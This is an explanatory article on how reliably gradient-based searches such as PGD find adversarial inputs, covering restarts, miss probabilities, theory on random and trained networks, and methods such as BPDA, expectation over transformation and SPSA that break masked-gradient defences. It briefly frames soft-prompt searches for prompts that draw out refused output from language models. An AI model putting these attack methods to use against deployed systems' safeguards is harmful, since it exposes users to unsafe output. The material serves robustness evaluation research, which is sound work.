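# How reliably gradient-based search finds adversarial inputs

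## What does it mean for a search to miss an adversarial input?

An adversarial input makes a neural network behave in a way its designers meant to exclude. The best-studied cases are images. Changing a photograph's pixels by amounts too small to see can make a classifier mislabel a photograph it had labelled correctly. Szegedy and colleagues described this effect in 2013. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) reports an extreme case in which changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel fooled Inception v3, a well-known image classifier. For a language model, an adversarial input might be a prompt that draws out instructions the model normally refuses to give.

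Researchers look for adversarial inputs to attack a system or to find out whether it is safe to use. Most of the strongest search methods follow gradients. They compute how the network's output would change if each number in the input moved a little, shift the input in the most useful direction, and repeat. Finding an adversarial input proves that one exists, but a search that finds none may have missed it. Most published defences against adversarial inputs looked sound at first because the searches used to test them were too weak.

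### Model, allowed set and loss

A classifier with fixed weights takes a list of numbers, x, as input. For a colour image from the CIFAR-10 dataset, which is 32 by 32 pixels, x contains 3,072 numbers. The classifier outputs one score per class, called a logit, and its answer is the class with the highest logit.

The allowed set S contains the inputs that the search may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) say that every claim of robustness should specify such a set, because nobody can properly test the claim without one. For images, S is usually everything within a distance ε of a given image x₀. Under the L∞ distance, no pixel value may change by more than ε. Under the L2 distance, the Euclidean length of the whole change may be at most ε.

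The search also needs a number that tells it how close it is, the attack loss. A convenient one is the margin between the right answer and the best wrong answer:

m(x) = r(x) − w(x)

The margin m(x) is r(x) − w(x), where r(x) is the logit of the correct class and w(x) is the largest logit among the other classes. If "cat" is correct and scores 5.1, and the runner-up "dog" scores 3.4, the margin is 1.7. The classifier is wrong when the margin is negative. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) frame the search as minimizing m(x) over S. Every point of S where m(x) is negative is a solution, and there may be none or a great many.

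Trying every point is possible in principle but impractical. With ε = 8 on the usual pixel scale of 0 to 255, each of the 3,072 numbers can take up to 17 whole values, so there can be about 10³⁷⁸⁰ images to try. Random sampling can also miss rare failures. Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching a failure.

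### Projected gradient descent

The standard gradient search, and the one behind most of the evidence on this subject, is projected gradient descent, or PGD. Each step is

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ − α ∇m(xₜ) )

where xₜ is the input after t steps. The gradient ∇m(xₜ) holds one entry for each coordinate of the input, the rate at which the margin rises when that coordinate rises. Subtracting the gradient therefore moves the input downhill, towards a smaller margin. The step size α controls how far. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, whose version became the common one, write a plus sign instead, because they climb a loss that is high when the network errs. They also keep only the sign of each entry in the gradient, so that every coordinate moves by exactly α.

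If a step moves the input outside the allowed set, the projection Π moves it back to the nearest allowed point. Under L∞, the projection clips each pixel value to the permitted range. If a pixel started at 100, the limit is 8 and the step takes it to 111, the projection returns it to 108. Under L2, if the change has grown to 1.25 times the permitted length, the projection multiplies the whole change by 0.8. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, point out that both projections have a closed formula, so nearly all the computation in a step goes into the gradient.

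The gradient describes only the immediate neighbourhood of the current point, so a run that follows it can get stuck at a local minimum, where the margin is still positive but every small move increases it. Carlini and Wagner addressed this by running the search again from several random points near the original image. Each new run from an independently drawn point is called a restart. Mądry and colleagues used 100,000 starting points per image for a handful of images, but still allowed that isolated, much better points might exist that none of those runs had reached.

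### Two valleys

An ordinary PGD run on an ordinary network is random only in its starting point. With a given starting point and step size, it always ends at the same point. (Repeating a run from x₀ without a random shift gives the tester no new information.) Every solution the search can reach therefore has a basin of attraction, the set of starting points from which the search ends there.

A made-up example in one dimension makes the sizes visible. Let the allowed set be the line from 0 to 1, and let the margin consist of straight segments through these points:

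| x | 0 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| margin m(x) | 1.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | −0.3 | 1.0 |

There are two valleys, separated by a crest at 0.98. The wide valley's lowest value is 0.4, which is above zero, so it contains no solution. The narrow valley contains a solution because it drops to −0.3. Suppose each run starts at a uniformly random point and moves downhill in steps of 0.001. Runs that start at 0.30 and 0.97 both end near 0.50, although 0.97 is only 0.02 from a solution. Only runs that start between 0.98 and 1 end at a solution. These starting points make up 2% of the line, so the per-run success probability, p, is 0.02.

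The solutions, which are the points with a negative margin, fill less than 0.5% of the line. Blind sampling has to land on one of them directly, but a search that follows the slope can reach one from starting points that cover more than four times as much of the line. In thousands of dimensions the gain can be far greater, which is the reason to use gradients.

The value of 0.02 for p depends on the search procedure as well as the model and the input, so a value measured with one attack does not carry over to another. If the tester draws starting points only from the middle half of the line, p falls to zero and no number of restarts will help. A much longer step could carry the search over the crest in either direction.

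### What an empty search leaves open

There are three separate questions about the narrow valley: whether a solution exists, whether any algorithm could find one with a practical amount of computation, and whether a particular run found one. Whether a solution exists depends only on the model and the allowed set. On the line, checking 1,000 evenly spaced points would find a solution, because the stretch of solutions is more than four spacings wide. The same grid would require far too much computation in 3,072 dimensions, so finding a solution there would take a different method, and a practical one may not exist. In the narrow valley, 98 runs in 100 fail to find a solution.

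An adversarial input can exist even if a search fails to find it. Mądry and colleagues compare their restriction to gradient-based attackers with the practice in cryptography, where a scheme counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing time can break it, even though the secret key exists. A network could in principle have adversarial inputs that are similarly hard to find.

A tester can verify a successful attack without trusting the search that produced it, by feeding the input back into the network and confirming that it lies in the allowed set and that the margin is negative. The check must use the real input format. PGD treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole numbers, so Carlini and Wagner rounded their results and counted only the attacks that still worked.

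When a search fails to find an adversarial input, either the allowed set contains none or the search was too weak to find one. The failed search looks the same in both cases. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) treats this ambiguity as the central difficulty in testing defences.

The ambiguity also affects the usual summary figure, robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the classifier still gets right under attack. If a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 test images correctly and an attack then breaks 400 of those, the measured robust accuracy is 50%. The true value cannot be higher, because the 400 broken images are proven cases, but it could be as low as zero if the attack missed solutions for the other 500. Robust accuracy measured by attack is therefore an upper bound. A lower bound requires a proof that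 no solution exists, which is much harder to get.

A weak search can greatly overstate a model's robustness. Uesato and colleagues re-tested a defence that passes each image through a denoising network before classifying it. Its robust accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, was 75% under the kind of attack its designers had used and 0% under a stronger one. The robust accuracy of PixelDefend, another defence that cleans up the image first, fell from 75% to under 10% on CIFAR-10. Overestimates are common. Croce and Hein ran a fixed set of attacks on more than 50 published models. For all but one of the models, they got a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported.

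### The chance of a miss

The miss probability is the chance that the whole search, including restarts, finds no solution when one exists. For a single run in the two-valley example, it is 1 − p, or 98%. Restarts lower it at a rate that depends on p.

Uesato and colleagues recommend thinking about new defences by asking whether the evaluation would have caught adversarial inputs if the model had any. The answer depends on the search, and one can often reason about it in advance, even though it is very hard to say whether the model has such inputs.

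What a tester usually wants to know is something else, namely how likely it is that a solution exists, given that the search found nothing. This is a different quantity from the miss probability, and confusing the two is the same mistake as reading a medical test's false-negative rate as the chance that a patient with a negative result is ill. Let b be the probability of a solution before the search and M the miss probability. A search can come back empty because it missed a solution, which has probability b·M, or because there was none, which has probability 1 − b. The chance that a solution exists after an empty search is therefore

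b·M / (b·M + 1 − b)

and it depends on b as much as on the quality of the search:

| Chance of a solution before the search | After an empty search with M = 98% | After an empty search with M = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98.98% | 83% |
| 50% | 49.5% | 4.8% |
| 1% | 0.98% | 0.05% |

One run of the two-valley search barely changes any of the rows, as expected. The top right cell is more worrying, because someone who began by expecting a solution should still think one probable even after a search that catches 95% of existing solutions has failed.

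For image classifiers, the top row looks closest to the truth. Carlini and Wagner's attacks succeeded on every image they tried, both on standard networks and on networks with a then-promising defence. Zimmermann and colleagues argue that people should assume by default that any new defence does not work. Neither paper gives a precise value for b, and probably nobody can. But researchers can study the miss probability by experiment, for instance by planting solutions and counting how many the search recovers.

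### Tokens and embeddings

So far we have assumed that an input is made of numbers that can change by small amounts, but text is different. A language model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and there is nothing halfway between two tokens. The network then looks up each token in a table that assigns it a vector, called the token's embedding, and computes with these vectors rather than with the tokens themselves.

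In T5, the language model used in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant, 2021), a prompt of n tokens becomes a table of n rows and e columns, where e is the length of one embedding. In an ordinary prompt, each row must come from the model's fixed list of embeddings. Lester and colleagues left the model unchanged and used gradient descent to set the table's entries, which could take any values. The result is a soft prompt. *Pre-train, Prompt, and Predict* (2021), a survey of prompting methods, defines soft prompts as prompts whose vectors need not be the embeddings of any words. For the largest T5 model, a soft prompt of five vectors has 20,480 free numbers, 4,096 per vector.

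PGD can run in this space much as it runs on pixels, given a suitable loss. If the unwanted behaviour is replying with a certain sentence, we can subtract the logit of the sentence's token at each position from the highest logit among the other tokens, and use the largest of these differences as m. When m is negative, a model that always outputs its top-scoring token will produce the sentence.

A text prompt is a soft prompt whose rows all come from the embedding table. The best soft prompt of a given length is therefore at least as good as the best text prompt of that length. *Prefix-Tuning* (Li and Liang, 2021) likewise treats tuning free embeddings as an upper bound on what any search over discrete prompts can achieve.

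Soft prefixes, which are vectors that need not match any token, can also produce many effects that no text can. Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025) show this clearly in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*. They trained small networks to predict coin flips, then looked for a prefix of six inputs that would prepare the network for a coin with a bias of 0.2. The only tokens were heads and tails, so there were 64 possible text prefixes, and they tried them all. A soft prefix of the same length beat the best of the 64, so a missed text prefix cannot explain the difference. These are toy models with two tokens, and the size of the effect may differ in large models.

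A soft prompt may trigger a behaviour even when no text prompt can, because it may not correspond to anything a person could type. But if the allowed soft prompts include the embeddings of all text prompts of a given length, and none of them triggers the behaviour, then no text prompt of that length does either. With images, rounding a continuous solution to a valid input has little effect, since each pixel value moves by at most half a unit out of 255. Where rounding did weaken an attack, Carlini and Wagner could always repair it by adjusting single pixel values. With text, the token nearest to a freely chosen vector may be far from it, and Lester and colleagues found that their learned prompts mostly made no sense when read as the nearest words.

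## Why does gradient descent usually find adversarial inputs?

The two-valley line had one dead end. A real classifier's margin varies over thousands of dimensions and could have an enormous number of dead ends, since nothing in the design of a neural network prevents them. Yet on ordinary image classifiers, a search that only moves downhill rarely gets stuck. The main explanation is that near a typical input a network behaves much like a linear function, which has the same slope everywhere and therefore no dead ends.

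### Many small changes add up

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) attributes adversarial inputs to the linear behavior of deep networks, at a time when others blamed their extreme non-linearity. It starts from a linear score, which multiplies each input coordinate by a weight and sums the results. If each coordinate may change by at most ε, the most damaging change moves every coordinate by ε, in a direction set by the sign of its weight. With n coordinates and weights of average size m, the score shifts by ε·m·n.

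With 1,000 coordinates, weights of +1 or −1, and ε = 0.01, the aligned change shifts the score by 1,000 × 0.01 = 10. If coin flips decide the directions instead, most of the contributions cancel, and the total shift is typically about √1,000 × 0.01, or 0.32. A random shift of 5, half the aligned shift, would be 16 standard deviations from the mean.

The aligned shift grows in proportion to n and the random one only in proportion to √n, so the gap widens with dimension:

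| Coordinates | Aligned shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.32 | 32 |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 31 | 0.55 | 55 |
| 268,203 (an input to Inception v3) | 2,682 | 5.2 | 518 |

Whether a shift of 10 changes the answer depends on the size of the original score. If the coordinates have size 1 and are unrelated to the weights, the score is a random sum with a typical size of about √n. With 1,000 coordinates, that is about 32, and a change of 0.032 per coordinate cancels it. With 268,203 coordinates, a change of 0.002 is enough. A trained classifier's scores are larger because training fits the weights to the images, so these figures only show how the required change shrinks as the dimension grows.

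In a network, the gradient of the loss plays the role that the weights play in a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues used it in a one-step attack, the fast gradient sign method, which moves each input coordinate by ε in the direction given by the sign of its gradient entry. For a linear classifier, this step is exactly the worst possible change of that size. It raised the error rate of one that told handwritten 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99% at ε = 0.25 on a pixel scale of 0 to 1. (That is a large change for a photograph, but these images are practically black and white.) The same step made a non-linear network misclassify 89.4% of handwritten digits, and with ε = 0.1 it made a convolutional network misclassify 87% of CIFAR-10 images.

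They also trained networks on images with random noise of the same size per pixel. These networks still misclassified at least 86% of the gradient-sign images, as expected if random changes rarely point in a direction that causes errors.

### How much of the gradient has to be right?

If the effect comes from adding up many small contributions, an attack should still work when many of the individual signs are wrong. Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, tested this on 1,000 random ImageNet images with the one-step attack and ε = 0.05. They gave a randomly chosen 20% of the coordinates the correct gradient sign and set the rest at random. More than 60% of the images were still misclassified. Random signs are right half the time, so about 60% of all the signs were correct.

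The linear argument explains this. The correct 20% contribute a fifth of the full shift, and the rest roughly cancel out. In the example with 1,000 coordinates, that leaves a shift of about 2, six times the typical random shift. At the input size of Inception v3, it leaves a shift of about 536, a hundred times the typical random shift.

An attacker who cannot compute gradients can therefore use a rough estimate instead. Measuring every gradient entry of Inception v3 by changing one input coordinate at a time would take 268,204 queries. Ilyas and colleagues' best attack succeeded with an average of 1,117 queries under the L∞ limit, and it failed on only 4.6% of images with a cap of 10,000 queries.

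A gradient also stays useful for some distance as the input moves. Ilyas and colleagues ran an attack driven by estimated gradients and compared the true gradients at successive steps. They found a cosine similarity of about 0.9, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. The correlation persisted even when they made a single step as large as the total change a typical attack is allowed to make.

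There is also evidence against the linear explanation. Many image classifiers use the ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides its input space into regions and is exactly linear inside each. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that images and their gradient-sign counterparts lie in different regions, and that a line in the gradient-sign direction crosses significantly more region boundaries than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the assumption behind the linear explanation.

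It does refute the strict version, in which the image and its altered copy share one linear region. But the search can succeed without this, because a path can cross many boundaries and still go steadily downhill if each crossing changes the slope only slightly. Counting the crossings doesn't measure how much the slope changes. The resemblance to a linear function does fade with distance from the original image. Mądry and colleagues found that the larger the allowed change, the less the successful changes resembled the gradient at the original image, and some even pointed against it. This is a good reason to recompute the gradient at every step, as PGD does.

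### Theorems on random networks

Mathematicians have proved that gradient search finds adversarial inputs for networks with random weights. Their theorems concern a network with a single output f(x), whose sign determines which of two classes the network predicts. The weights come from a normal distribution, scaled so that signals keep roughly the same size from layer to layer, as is standard before training. The input has d coordinates of size about 1, so its Euclidean length is about √d.

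The shortest version of the argument is in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Mehalel, 2026). Suppose that

- the output at x is at most a in size,
- the gradient at x has length at least C, and
- within a distance of 2a/C from x, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

The gradient then has length at least 2C/3 throughout that neighbourhood. Following it for a distance of 2a/C changes the output by at least 2a/C × 2C/3 = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the output changes sign. If a and C were both 1, the search would need to travel a distance of 2, whereas an input with 3,072 coordinates has length 55.

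The hard part is to show that random networks meet these conditions. The output stays small because random contributions cancel, as in the linear example, while the gradient keeps a roughly constant length. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) shows that for smooth activation functions the curvature of f is only about 1/√d, so the gradient barely changes over a distance of a few units. The surface may be very complicated over distances of about √d, the length of the input, but the search doesn't have to go that far.

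*Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved the first theorem of this kind. Its proof is different and does not require the gradient to keep its direction. As the input moves, some ReLUs switch off, which removes columns from the weight matrices. But when a matrix is much wider than it is tall, any sizeable share of its columns still spans the output space. The gradient therefore cannot vanish near x, so the search does not get stuck before the output's sign flips.

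*Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks* (Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri, 2021) extended the one-step result to deeper networks. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) proved that adversarial inputs exist for convolutional networks, the standard design for images, but gave no way to find them. The following year, Daniely and Mehalel showed how to find them.

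| Theorem | Random networks covered | Search that succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Daniely and Schacham | ReLU, fixed depth, each layer a vanishing fraction of the one before | gradient descent with very small steps |
| Bubeck and colleagues | two layers; smooth activation, or ReLU with somewhat more neurons than inputs; width less than exponential in d | one gradient step |
| Bartlett and colleagues | ReLU, fixed depth, layer widths within a polynomial of each other | one gradient step |
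| Daniely and Mehalel | convolutional, fixed depth, smooth activation (not ReLU), layers that shrink by a constant factor | one gradient step |

Each theorem fixes an input and then draws the weights. In the first three results, the search succeeds with a probability that approaches 1 in large enough networks. In the last, the probability is at least 0.95. The required change is about ‖x‖/√d long in all four, up to logarithmic factors in some. No attack could succeed with a much smaller change, because even a random linear function requires a change of that order.

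Bubeck and colleagues checked their result on 100 random networks with 100 random inputs each. In networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 input dimensions and 50 neurons, a single step along the gradient flipped all 10,000 outputs. A single step also flipped every output in networks with up to six hidden layers, but the deeper networks had to be larger. But Bartlett and colleagues prove that if the number of layers grows as a polynomial in the input dimension d, a random network computes a nearly constant function, so there is no adversarial input to find.

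### Networks after training

Deployed networks are trained, and Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022) object in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* that properties of random networks may not survive training. Bartlett and colleagues themselves leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

An early experiment suggests that something similar holds in small trained networks. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even handwritten digits from odd ones, then ran gradient descent from 1,000 images. For most of these images, which had length 28, it found an adversarial input a few units away.

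Vardi and colleagues studied two-layer ReLU networks trained to completion by gradient descent with very small steps, on inputs that are nearly perpendicular to one another. They proved that a robust network exists for such data. In it, each training example has its own neuron, which responds to no other example, and flipping any answer takes a change comparable to the length of the input. They also proved that training instead leads to a network in which a much smaller change flips every training example. This change is the sum of the training inputs of one class minus the sum of those of the other, scaled down. With about as many examples as dimensions, and inputs almost exactly perpendicular, its length stays constant as the dimension d grows, while the inputs have length √d.

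Their theorem applies only when the number of training examples is at most roughly the number of dimensions, or fewer if the inputs overlap more. But in their experiments, the same change flipped almost all the labels in much larger datasets. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed the limit for data in well-separated clusters and proved the result for test inputs as well as training examples. A single change again works for nearly every input.

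These two theorems establish that adversarial inputs exist, but neither analyses a gradient search for them. They make it less likely that the adversarial inputs in such networks are isolated points, since the same direction leads to them from every input. Both theorems are limited to two-layer networks with ordinary training, which doesn't include attacked inputs.

Adversarial training, which trains the network on attacked inputs, can make a single gradient step much less effective. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on images altered by their one-step attack, its error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. According to Bubeck and colleagues, Mądry and colleagues later showed that attacks with several steps still fool networks trained this way. Some trained networks therefore have adversarial inputs even though a single gradient step usually fails to find one, which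 is the opposite of what the random-network theorems would predict. Bubeck and colleagues say that explaining this theoretically remains a challenge.

One recent result does apply to trained networks, but it limits what PGD can do instead of guaranteeing success. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) considers PGD with steps of length at most α on a loss whose gradient changes at a bounded rate L. A single step can then raise the loss by at most

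α‖g‖ + Lα²/2

where ‖g‖ is the length of the gradient at the current point. If α is 0.1, the gradient has length 0.01 and the curvature term is negligible, a step gains at most 0.001. A search that has to raise the loss by 1 would need at least 1,000 such steps, however close the solution may be. Short runs can therefore miss solutions that longer runs would reach. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) says that strong PGD attacks may need thousands of steps before they measure robustness accurately.

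### A hundred thousand restarts

For networks that no theorem covers, the best-known evidence is the restart experiment by Mądry and colleagues. They tested ordinary and adversarially trained networks on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, with 100,000 runs per image, and continued each run until its loss stopped rising. The loss was cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct class.

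For any one image and network, the runs' final losses fell in a narrow range with no extreme outliers. Their end points were about as far apart as random points in the allowed set, and the corresponding changes to the image were nearly perpendicular to one another. On a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above that of a random point. The loss therefore appears to have a great many separate peaks of almost equal height, and it hardly matters which one a run climbs. Mądry and colleagues compare this to the folklore explanation that training works because a network's training loss has many local minima of similar value.

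They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients of the loss would find much better points than PGD does, so a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks. Other attacks on their PGD-trained networks gave the conjecture some support. Under the strongest attacks they tried, the digit network kept an accuracy of more than 89% and the CIFAR-10 network kept 46%.

### What agreement between runs leaves open

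The conjecture is hardly needed on an ordinary network, because once a run ends in a misclassification, the attacker has succeeded, even if another input has a higher loss. It matters on adversarially trained networks, where the final losses were much lower. If every run ends at a similarly low loss and the classifier is still right, the tester has to infer from the runs' agreement that no input with a much higher loss exists. That inference can be wrong, because all the runs can miss the same input.

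In many dimensions, even a peak with a wide basin of attraction can be hard to find, because the basin can fill a tiny part of the allowed set. For example, a basin that spans half the permitted range in each of 20 coordinates and the whole range in all the others fills 1/2²⁰ of the set, or about one part in a million. There is about a 90% chance that 100,000 random starts would all miss it. Mądry and colleagues allowed for such peaks and claimed only that gradient methods would have trouble finding them.

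Models with similar average losses can also differ in how many images they misclassify. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) compares two adversarially trained models whose average loss curves under a 20-step PGD attack were nearly identical, with final values only 0.052 apart, but whose robust accuracies differed substantially. Part of the difference may come from measuring the losses at a limit of ε = 0.1 and the accuracies at ε = 0.2. But averaging alone could produce such a result. Suppose one ten-class model has a loss of 0.39 on each of 100 images, and another has a loss of 0.10 on 90 images and 3.00 on the other ten. Both average 0.39. The first model classifies every image correctly, while the second gets ten wrong, because a loss of 3.00 means the correct class has a probability of only 5%.

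*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) says that most attacks benefit from restarts, especially against models trained for robustness. Restarts wouldn't help if all runs on an image ended equally well, so this suggests that on such models the starting point often decides whether a run succeeds.

*Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) gives four direct counterexamples, CIFAR-10 images on which PGD failed in all 20 restarts of 200 steps each. A different gradient attack, which targets each wrong class in turn, found adversarial inputs for all four. The researchers selected these images because the two attacks disagreed, so the examples don't show how common such misses are. The loss surface around the images was smooth, but in the slice the researchers plotted, PGD moved in the same direction from a large part of the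 allowed set.

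## What makes gradient search fail when a solution exists?

PGD had usable gradients on those four images but still went the wrong way. In most documented failures, either the model's gradients were useless for the search, or the tester chose the wrong loss, stopped too early or made a programming mistake. Researchers call it gradient masking when a model has adversarial inputs but its gradients do not help an attack find them.

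Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found that it was common. They examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed robustness against an attacker who knows the whole model, but offered no proof. Seven of the nine relied on masked gradients. New attacks broke six of these completely and one partly:

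| Defence | Data | Masking | Robust accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 0% |
| Input transformations | ImageNet | shattered and random | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality (a detector) | CIFAR-10 | shattered | 5% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | random | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | random | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | vanishing | 9% |
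| Defense-GAN | handwritten digits | vanishing | 55% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | none | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | none | 15% |

The rows use different datasets and limits, so they are not comparable. For the last two defences, the attacks roughly confirmed the accuracy the designers had reported.

### Shattered gradients

Software computes a network's gradient by multiplying the slopes of its layers, working back from the output to the input. If any layer has a slope of zero, the whole product is zero.

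Thermometer encoding adds a layer that converts each pixel value into a code that changes only when the value crosses a threshold. With ten levels, for example, 0.66 and 0.67 both become 1111110000. The code jumps at each threshold, so its slope is undefined there and zero everywhere else, and ordinary PGD has no useful gradient to follow. Adversarial inputs still exist, because a change of up to 0.031 can move more than half of all pixel values across a threshold.

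When a layer has no useful gradient, Athalye and colleagues run the real model on the forward pass and replace that layer with a similar smooth function on the backward pass. They call this backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). For thermometer encoding, they replaced each jump with a ramp. For filters that return nearly the same image, such as JPEG compression, they treated the slope as 1. BPDA's gradients are slightly wrong, so the search often needs more steps, but an attack can succeed even when many of the gradient's signs are wrong.

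Thermometer encoding kept 50% accuracy under its designers' own attack but 0% under BPDA. When the designers added adversarial training, accuracy was 80% under their attack and 30% under BPDA, which is worse than adversarial training without the encoding. The network had trained against the designers' weak attack, so it never learned to resist a stronger one.

### Random gradients

Some defences randomly change the image or the network on each run. One defence enlarges a 299-pixel-wide image to a random size of up to 330 pixels, then places it at a random position in a 331-pixel frame. There are about 12,500 possible outcomes, and a gradient computed for one may be wrong for the next.

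Uesato and colleagues describe how the defense's designers attacked 21 fixed random outcomes at once and reported an accuracy of 32.8%. The designers dismissed an attack on a larger selection as computationally impossible, but an attacker doesn't need to cover every outcome. Athalye and colleagues drew new outcomes at each step and averaged the gradients, a technique called expectation over transformation. Averaging keeps the changes that work against most outcomes, while effects specific to single draws tend to cancel. Accuracy fell to 0%, even though they counted an image as broken only if the model misclassified it in all ten trials. Against stochastic activation pruning, which switches off neurons at random, ten draws per step were enough.

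A model with no randomness can cause similar trouble if its surface is jagged. The defence k-Winners-Take-All keeps only the k largest outputs of each layer and sets the others to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs survive, making the prediction jump. The gradient at one point is then a poor predictor of how the model behaves at nearby points. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, attacked this defence by averaging the loss over 2,000 random points around the current input, which smooths out the jumps.

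### Vanishing gradients

PixelDefend uses a generative model to redraw each image before classifying it, one small adjustment after another. For backpropagation, this long computation is equivalent to an extremely deep network. If each of 100 layers multiplies the gradient by 0.9, only about 0.003% of it reaches the input. (If each multiplies it by 1.1, it grows nearly 14,000-fold, which is no more useful.)

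PixelDefend redraws each image before classifying it. Its paper ruled out a gradient attack on the whole system because the redrawing step is hard to differentiate through, and reported 46% accuracy under attack with an ordinary classifier. Athalye and colleagues kept the redrawing in the forward pass but skipped it when computing gradients, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

Defense-GAN, which works similarly, was harder to break. It replaces each image with the closest one that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial inputs among the images this network can produce, which a perfect version of the defence would leave unchanged. The real version alters them because its search for the closest image is imprecise. A second attack, with BPDA, succeeded on only 45% of images. The defence is therefore robust on at most 55%, since a stronger attack might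 succeed on more.

### Searching without gradients

Uesato and colleagues avoided masked gradients by not using them. Their search, SPSA, draws a random vector v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and computes the margin m on both sides of the current input x:

( m(x + δv) − m(x − δv) ) / 2δ

This estimates the slope along v. Averaging over many random vectors gives a direction for the next step. Because δ is small but finite, the two points can lie on different stairs of a staircase-shaped function, so the estimate can be nonzero even though the slope at x is zero.

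The method reduced the accuracy of a JPEG-compression defence on ImageNet from 15% to 0%, and Uesato and colleagues also used it to break PixelDefend. Its disadvantage is that gradient-free searches are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

Uesato and colleagues also used SPSA to check whether adversarial training makes PGD miss adversarial inputs that exist. On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, accuracy was 47% under a gradient-based attack and 51% under SPSA. SPSA found adversarial inputs that PGD had missed for only 0.2% of images. This is evidence against heavy gradient masking, but Uesato and colleagues call it far from conclusive. SPSA was the weaker attack overall, and both searches could have missed the same inputs.

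### Saturated losses

PGD can also lose its gradient on a network with no masking layer at all, if the attack uses an unsuitable loss. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −log p. Its gradient is

(p − 1)∇r + Σ pᵢ∇zᵢ

where p and r are the probability and the logit of the correct class, and the sum runs over the wrong classes, with probabilities pᵢ and logits zᵢ. If the network is very confident, p is close to 1 and every pᵢ is close to 0, so all the terms are tiny.

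Computers can round a very small gradient to zero. Without this rounding, the gradient would still be usable under L∞, where PGD needs only the signs. For example, a two-class classifier that gives "cat" a logit of 5.1 and "dog" a logit of 3.4 assigns "cat" a probability of 85%. Multiplying all logits by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer for any image, but here it lowers the probability of "dog" to about 10⁻⁷⁴, which is too small for the usual 32-bit number format.

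Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a published CIFAR-10 model. Nearly every entry of its gradient was exactly zero, and PGD was ineffective. Dividing the logits by a constant, which doesn't change the model's answers, made the estimate of its robustness much more accurate. Training with defensive distillation, an early defence, also produces gradients that are mostly zero.

The margin uses logits directly and avoids most of the problem, although an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. Croce and Hein therefore divide the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits, and call the resulting loss the difference of logits ratio. If the third class in the example had a logit of 1.1, the ratio would be 1.7/4.0 = 0.425 at any scale. But Pintor and colleagues found a defence that saturates this loss as well, because its logits tend to be nearly equal,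 which makes the denominator extremely small.

### Step size and number of steps

A fixed step size can limit a search even when the gradients are good. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 steps on four robust models, using seven fixed step sizes. The loss levelled off too early at every step size.

The proposed alternative, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε, the full width of the permitted range. At set checkpoints, it halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint improved the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. After halving, it resumes from the best point found so far. The search therefore explores widely at first and makes small corrections later.

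The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in tests on 43 models. Average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the strongest fixed-step version of PGD with cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD lowered it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with the difference of logits ratio loss.

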